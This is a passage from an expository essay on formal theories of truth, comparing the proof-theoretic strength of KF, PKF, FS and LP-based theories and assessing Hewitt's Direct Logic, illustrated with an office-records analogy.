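3. So every theorem of arithmetic is true₁, by induction on the length of its proof.
4. "0 = 1" is not true₁, so arithmetic does not prove it.

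The conclusion that arithmetic is consistent is itself a statement about numbers, because proofs have numerical codes, but by Gödel's second theorem arithmetic cannot prove it. Each further level can likewise prove that the level below it is consistent. We can therefore measure the strength of a theory without levels by how many levels of the hierarchy it takes to prove the same sentences about numbers. Logicians call the hierarchy ramified truth when it is written as a system of axioms.

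The levels can continue past all the finite ones. If an auditor signs sentences at every finite level, then "Everything the auditor signed is true" needs a truth predicate that covers all those levels, so it belongs to a level above them. Ordinals number these levels. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, and the next is ω + 1. Larger ordinals can be pictured as page counts. The pages of one endless book, read in order, have length ω. The pages of an endless row of such books have length ω², and those of an endless row of such rows have length ω³. The first ordinal after all these powers is ω^ω. Larger still are ω^(ω^ω) and taller towers of exponents, and the first ordinal after all the finite towers is ε₀ ("epsilon-zero").

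### KF and PKF

Solomon Feferman's theory KF (Kripke–Feferman) uses classical logic to describe Kripke's fixed points from outside. According to its axioms, "A and B" is true if and only if both parts are, and "A is true" is true if and only if A is. No axiom makes ¬A true whenever A is not true, so KF can describe a sentence that is neither true nor false. Feferman showed in 1991 that KF matches the levels of the hierarchy below ε₀.

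KF achieves this strength at the price of some odd theorems about the liar sentence λ. Halbach and Horsten (2006), in *Axiomatizing Kripke's Theory of Truth*, use a version with the extra axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation. In this version, one can argue:

1. Suppose λ is true.
2. λ is the sentence "λ is not true", so by KF's axioms the negation of λ is true too.
3. No sentence is true together with its negation, so λ is not true.
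4. Line 3 is λ itself, so KF has proved λ.

KF thus proves a sentence and also proves that the sentence is not true. Dropping the extra axiom doesn't remove the mismatch. Halbach and Horsten show that even without that axiom, KF becomes inconsistent if we add rules that always let us infer "A is true" once we have proved A, and A once we have proved "A is true".

Halbach and Horsten designed PKF, or partial Kripke–Feferman, to remove the mismatch between what KF proves and what it proves true. PKF's truth axioms resemble KF's, but its logic is the non-classical logic of the fixed points. As a result, PKF proves A exactly when it proves "A is true". They also proved that PKF matches only the levels of the hierarchy below ω^ω.

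Their proof rebuilds the levels inside PKF. A sentence counts as true at a given level if it is true and belongs to the language for which that level defines truth. The proof mainly has to show that every sentence of these languages is either true or not true, so that classical logic applies to it. If this holds for one level, it holds for the next. PKF needs transfinite induction to extend the result to every level below some ordinal. By this principle, if each level below the ordinal has a property whenever all earlier levels have it, then every level below the ordinal has it. The number of levels PKF can rebuild depends on how much of this induction it can prove for sentences containing "true".

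### Where PKF loses levels

PKF has ordinary induction over 0, 1, 2 and so on, even for sentences about truth. The office could use it to prove that every line of a log is true, provided that the first line is true and the truth of each line guarantees the truth of the next. From ordinary induction, PKF works its way up to longer orderings:

1. If a property holds below level β, it holds at β, and so below β + 1.
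2. By ordinary induction we can repeat line 1 any number of times, so the property holds below β + ω.
3. We can repeat line 2 any number of times in the same way, so the property holds below β + ω².
4. Another round gives β + ω³, and so on.

Each round raises the exponent by one, so PKF can reach ω^k for any particular number k. A single proof that reaches ω^ω would have to use induction on k, applied to the sentence "For every β, if the property holds below β, then it holds below β + ω^k".

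The obstacle is PKF's only conditional, "not A, or B", which is unreliable when A is not plainly true or false. For example, PKF cannot prove "if A then A" when A is the liar sentence. It can carry out each round as an inference, but it can't express that inference as a sentence and then apply induction to it.

A classical theory can, and Gerhard Gentzen's proof uses a sentence of this kind to extend induction from any ordinal α to ω^α. Repeating the step gives induction up to ω^ω, then up to ω^(ω^ω), and so up to every ordinal below ε₀.

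Halbach and Nicolai confirmed the source of the loss by restricting induction in both theories to sentences without "true". PKF then proves exactly the sentences that KF proves to be true, and neither theory proves more about numbers than ordinary arithmetic does. The theories therefore differ only when induction covers sentences about truth, so the axioms for truth do not cause the loss.

### Is this a cost of non-classical logic?

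Halbach and Nicolai conclude that the weaker logic damages mathematical reasoning. Mathematicians use induction in every subject, and nobody asks for a new justification when they move from numbers to algebra or physics. Anyone who adopts PKF makes truth the one exception. The damage also extends to arithmetic, because KF proves sentences about numbers that PKF cannot, including one that expresses PKF's consistency. Halbach and Nicolai direct this argument at logicians who accept classical logic elsewhere and think restricting it for "true" does almost no harm. They admit it will not persuade someone who thinks classical logic gives a false account of truth.

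The argument is right about PKF, but classical logic alone is not enough to recover the missing levels. In FS, a classical theory by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, a proof of A yields a proof of "A is true" and vice versa, as in PKF. Halbach and Horsten report that FS matches only the finite levels, far fewer than PKF. KF recovers more levels than either by giving up this exchange. So part of the loss that Halbach and Nicolai attribute to non-classical logic comes from treating A and "A is true" alike.

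Logicians have also found three ways to recover the lost levels. The most direct is to add the missing induction. Carlo Nicolai showed in 2018 that PKF with transfinite induction for all ordinals below ε₀ proves exactly the sentences that KF proves to be true. *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* (Castaldo and Stern, 2020) extended this to inferences, showing that the strengthened PKF allows an inference exactly when KF proves that it leads from truths to a truth.

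The added induction is safe, since one cannot descend forever through these ordinals. But a user of PKF has to assume it as an extra axiom, whereas a classical reasoner can derive it from ordinary induction. The result still partly answers Feferman's doubt about sustained reasoning, because a reasoner can work classically in KF, however long the argument, and then keep only what KF proves to be true. William Reinhardt proposed this instrumental use of KF in the 1980s.

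Field instead adds a predicate, "strongly classical", for sentences to which classical logic applies. "True and strongly classical" then behaves like truth in KF, while "S is true" remains interchangeable with S. This recovers the levels below ε₀. A further rule extends the result to Γ₀, a much larger ordinal that many logicians regard as the limit of reasoning that builds each level only from earlier ones. The theory also avoids KF's odd result about the liar. In Field's theory, a sentence that denies that it is both true and strongly classical is true but not strongly classical.

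The third remedy is to add the missing conditional, as Fischer, Nicolai and Dopico Fernandez (2020) do in *Nonclassical truth with classical strength*. In their theory, "if A then B" holds at a fixed point when B holds at every fixed point that extends it and makes A true. Gentzen's proof then works almost unchanged, and the theory matches KF. However, this conditional obeys both modus ponens and contraction, so Curry's paradox would return if the truth schema applied to sentences containing it. Fischer and colleagues therefore restrict the schema to sentences without the conditional, which brings back one step of Tarski's hierarchy.

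With these remedies, a non-classical theory can be as strong as KF, though each requires an addition that KF does not need. Rumfitt's *In defence of PKF* (2023) defends the original theory on the ground that it captures a central sense of the word "true", a defence compatible with PKF proving less about numbers than KF.

The missing levels matter little for an office, because finitely many documents need only finitely many levels, if they can be assigned levels at all, and PKF has those and infinitely many more. They do matter to someone who wants to use truth to prove that strong theories are consistent.

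### Gaps and contradictions

Kripke's fixed points can have gaps, which are sentences with the value *neither*, or gluts, which are sentences with the value *both*. Only a logic that allows gluts can treat two conflicting records as both true. Castaldo and Stern pair a version of KF with a version of PKF for each of these logics:

| Logic of the PKF version | Values besides *true* and *false* | What follows from A and ¬A |
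|---|---|---|
| K3 | *neither* | every sentence |
| LP | *both* | not every sentence |
| Symmetric Kleene logic | *neither* or *both*, but never both values in one model | "B or not B" for every B, but not every B |
| FDE | *neither* and *both* | not every sentence |

K3, Field's preferred logic, allows only gaps and keeps explosion. Halbach and Horsten designed PKF with gaps in mind but used the symmetric logic, in which explosion fails. KF's logic is classical, so every version keeps explosion, even those that allow a sentence and its negation both to be true.

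A theory can tolerate contradictions without losing further levels of the hierarchy. Halbach and Horsten state that their result also holds for theories with both gaps and gluts, or with gluts alone. LP with a truth predicate therefore recovers the levels below ω^ω, as the original PKF does. If we add transfinite induction below ε₀, Castaldo and Stern's theorem applies to the LP version too.

This strength depends on treating numbers classically. In all these versions of PKF, every sentence follows from a contradiction about numbers. If the office adds the payroll manual's slip "12 + 13 = 26" as a premise, the theory becomes trivial, as Direct Logic does when it imports classical mathematics. A contradiction about whether Employee 12 is active need not do this, unless the office also requires classical logic for employment records. The published theories cover only arithmetic and truth, so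 somebody would still have to extend the strength results to a language that can describe employees.

### The hierarchy, LP and Direct Logic compared

The table compares the classical hierarchy with the LP version of PKF and two stages of Direct Logic. "Typed" refers to the versions from 2015 on, which use types to exclude self-referential propositions.

| Question | Classical hierarchy | LP with truth | Direct Logic, February 2010 | Typed Direct Logic |
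|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it discuss its own proofs? | yes, but it proves them sound only from the level above | yes, but it cannot prove them sound | yes, with some restrictions | yes, and it assumes that they are sound |
| Does it survive a contradiction in its data? | no | yes, unless the contradiction is about numbers | no | not shown |
| How many levels does it match? | as many as its users build | those below ω^ω, or below ε₀ with added induction | no meaningful figure | no established figure |
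| Is non-triviality proved? | yes, in a stronger theory | yes, in a stronger theory | no, and it fails if the data conflict | no |
| Do working systems use it? | proof assistants use a related device | no known example | no known example | no known example |

Any theory with enough arithmetic can describe its own proofs, so the dispute is about whether it can prove them sound. Halbach and Horsten point out that PKF cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem. The LP version has the same limit because it also uses classical logic for statements about numbers, which include statements about provability. The draft on PA* claims that a theory based on LP can prove its own soundness. This requires modus ponens to fail sometimes for sentences about numbers, since otherwise Löb's theorem applies. But then the proof that LP with truth matches the levels below ω^ω no longer works,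 so a theory based on LP can't both match those levels and prove its own soundness.

In the 2010 version of Direct Logic, a theory can express statements about its own inferences without a hierarchy of levels. The restriction is that only some propositions can be turned into stored sentences and back with a result that counts as equivalent to the original. The typed versions assume the soundness principle for mathematics, so the "yes" in the table is not evidence that the proofs are sound.

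**Contradictory data.** The hierarchy fails this test because its logic is classical, not because it has levels. An office could use LP for employment records at every level and still use classical logic for numbers, which would preserve all the levels of truth about numbers.

The 2010 rules of Direct Logic and the implication rules printed in 2014 are both explosive, and Hewitt's later texts contain no proof that the typed system avoids the problem. Hewitt would still dispute both "no" and "not shown" for Direct Logic.

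The hierarchy has no fixed height, but users must justify each extension. If they add a level only after using the earlier levels to prove that the ordering up to it is sound, they can reach every level below Γ₀.

The 2010 version gets no figure because it is trivial. It proves every sentence about numbers, including the false ones, so counting levels makes no sense for it. Hewitt claims that the typed theory of the natural numbers proves every truth about them, which would put it above every level in the hierarchy, but the argument for that claim is circular. The proofs that people can write down form an ordinary axiomatizable system whose strength has not been determined.

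**Non-triviality.** The entries for the hierarchy and for LP rest on models. The model for the hierarchy uses the natural numbers and interprets each truth predicate as the set of true sentences from the levels below it. The model for LP is a fixed point with gluts. Both are constructed in a stronger theory, such as set theory, so a sceptic about set theory can doubt them equally. Direct Logic has no comparable model. Hewitt requires the classical part to be consistent "to avoid security holes", but this requirement does not show that the system meets it.

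**Working systems.** The entry for the hierarchy is generous, because the levels in Lean and Rocq sort types, not uses of "true". Their success is still some evidence for the hierarchy, but not for its rivals. The program that Allen and colleagues tested on medicines reasons with *both* and *neither*, but it is a prototype and has no truth predicate. Hewitt describes Direct Logic as "well suited in practice" for large software systems, but a record of its use on such a system would be better evidence than his judgement.
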